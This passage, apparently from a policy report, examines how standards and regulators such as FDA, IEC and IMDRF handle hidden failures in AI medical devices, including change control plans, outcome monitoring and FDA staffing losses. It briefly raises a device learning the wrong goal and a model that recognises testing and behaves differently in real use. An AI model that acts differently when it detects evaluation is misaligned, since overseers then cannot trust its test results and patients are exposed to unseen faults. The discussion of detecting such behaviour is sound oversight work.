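The table omits the second edition of IEC 62304 because the draft leaves most of these problems to other standards. A change control plan binds the firm that proposes it, but it covers only the failures that the firm's chosen tests can detect.

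The texts that come closest to describing shortcuts are not binding. The two binding texts approach the problem through the data, which helps if the firm knows which features to compare. This is still an improvement on the older standards. A firm that skipped a comparison between scanners could once have said that no standard suggested it, but that excuse is now much weaker.

A rule can also lead a firm to find a failure that the rule doesn't name. Because the AI Act requires robustness, a firm might test an insulin controller on patients who skip lunch and discover that it learned the wrong goal, even if the firm has never heard of goal misgeneralization. The IMDRF draft's closest advice on the subject is to watch for generative devices that deviate from their training objectives. But goal misgeneralization can be present from the first day, leaving no later deviation to notice.

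The same draft suggests keeping records of users' questions to a language model and its answers, in order to detect misuse. A firm could also use these records to check whether the model behaves differently on the wards than in testing, as a system that recognises a test might, although no text contains an instruction to do so.

### Extend the old system or build another?

Most of these texts favour extending the existing system. IMDRF says that risk management for learned devices follows the same basic framework as for other devices. NSF praises ISO/TS 24971-2 because manufacturers can adopt it without restructuring their quality systems. A US health department spokesperson similarly told Reuters that FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

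Extending existing rules has practical advantages. Auditors already know how to ask for a plan, acceptance criteria and a record of the results, so they could start checking a firm's analysis of its data fairly soon. US firms must already validate their devices, so FDA could decide, without a new law, that a test at one hospital does not validate a tool meant for all hospitals.

Regulators can also give voluntary standards authority by recognising them as relevant to market entry. But according to IEC, they have recognised only about a third of the standards from the committee responsible for IEC 62304. A good standard can therefore exist for years with little effect on what firms must show.

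In a Reuters article published by Tuoi Tre News, Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University's medical school, said the traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. He objected that regulators rely on manufacturers to do a good job. Most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients, and their makers can cite older devices that had no AI.

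A separate regime could respond to this by making clearance expire after a fixed period unless the firm showed how the device had performed in use, or by requiring the firm to report patients' outcomes continuously. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly performance reports, which go some way towards the second option, but they would add these to the present system rather than replace it.

Suppose the second hospital sees 200 patients with pneumonia a year. The tool misses 80 of them, but would miss 16 if it performed as well as it does at the home hospital. If clearance lasted three years and nobody checked the tool before it expired, there would be 192 extra misses. With quarterly reports on outcomes at each hospital, the firm would see 20 misses in the first 50 cases and could act after about 16 extra misses.

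Unlike a list of failures, monitoring outcomes does not depend on anyone having thought of the failure. It would show that the tool did badly whether the cause was a stamp, a wrong goal or something nobody has described yet. It would also measure a system in real use, where its ability to recognise a test no longer matters. But it detects a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and it could easily overlook a rare fault at a small hospital.

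A regime written for learned devices would depend, as enforcement of the present rules does, on hospitals sharing patients' outcomes, which most of the new texts do not require. If the present system were extended to require this, it might work just as well, so collecting the outcomes probably matters more than which regime is chosen.

Either approach needs specialists, and FDA has lost many of them. According to Reuters, its Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, has lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. FDA's imaging and software unit also lost AI scientists, and the two units together lost about 25 of some 70 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled.

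Some of the lost work could catch hidden faults. The imaging unit's scientists tried to "break" the models in devices by testing them in various clinical situations, and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. They also explained the technology to senior regulators, some of whom, according to one former employee, had no idea how it worked.

Change control plans make this loss more serious. With ordinary submissions, a reviewer who overlooks a weak test may catch it when the firm next changes the device. Under a plan, the reviewer judges the testing method once, and the firm can use it for every retraining the plan allows. A reviewer who did not ask where the 100 test cases came from would have approved the version that found 95% of pneumonias at the home hospital but 55% at the second.
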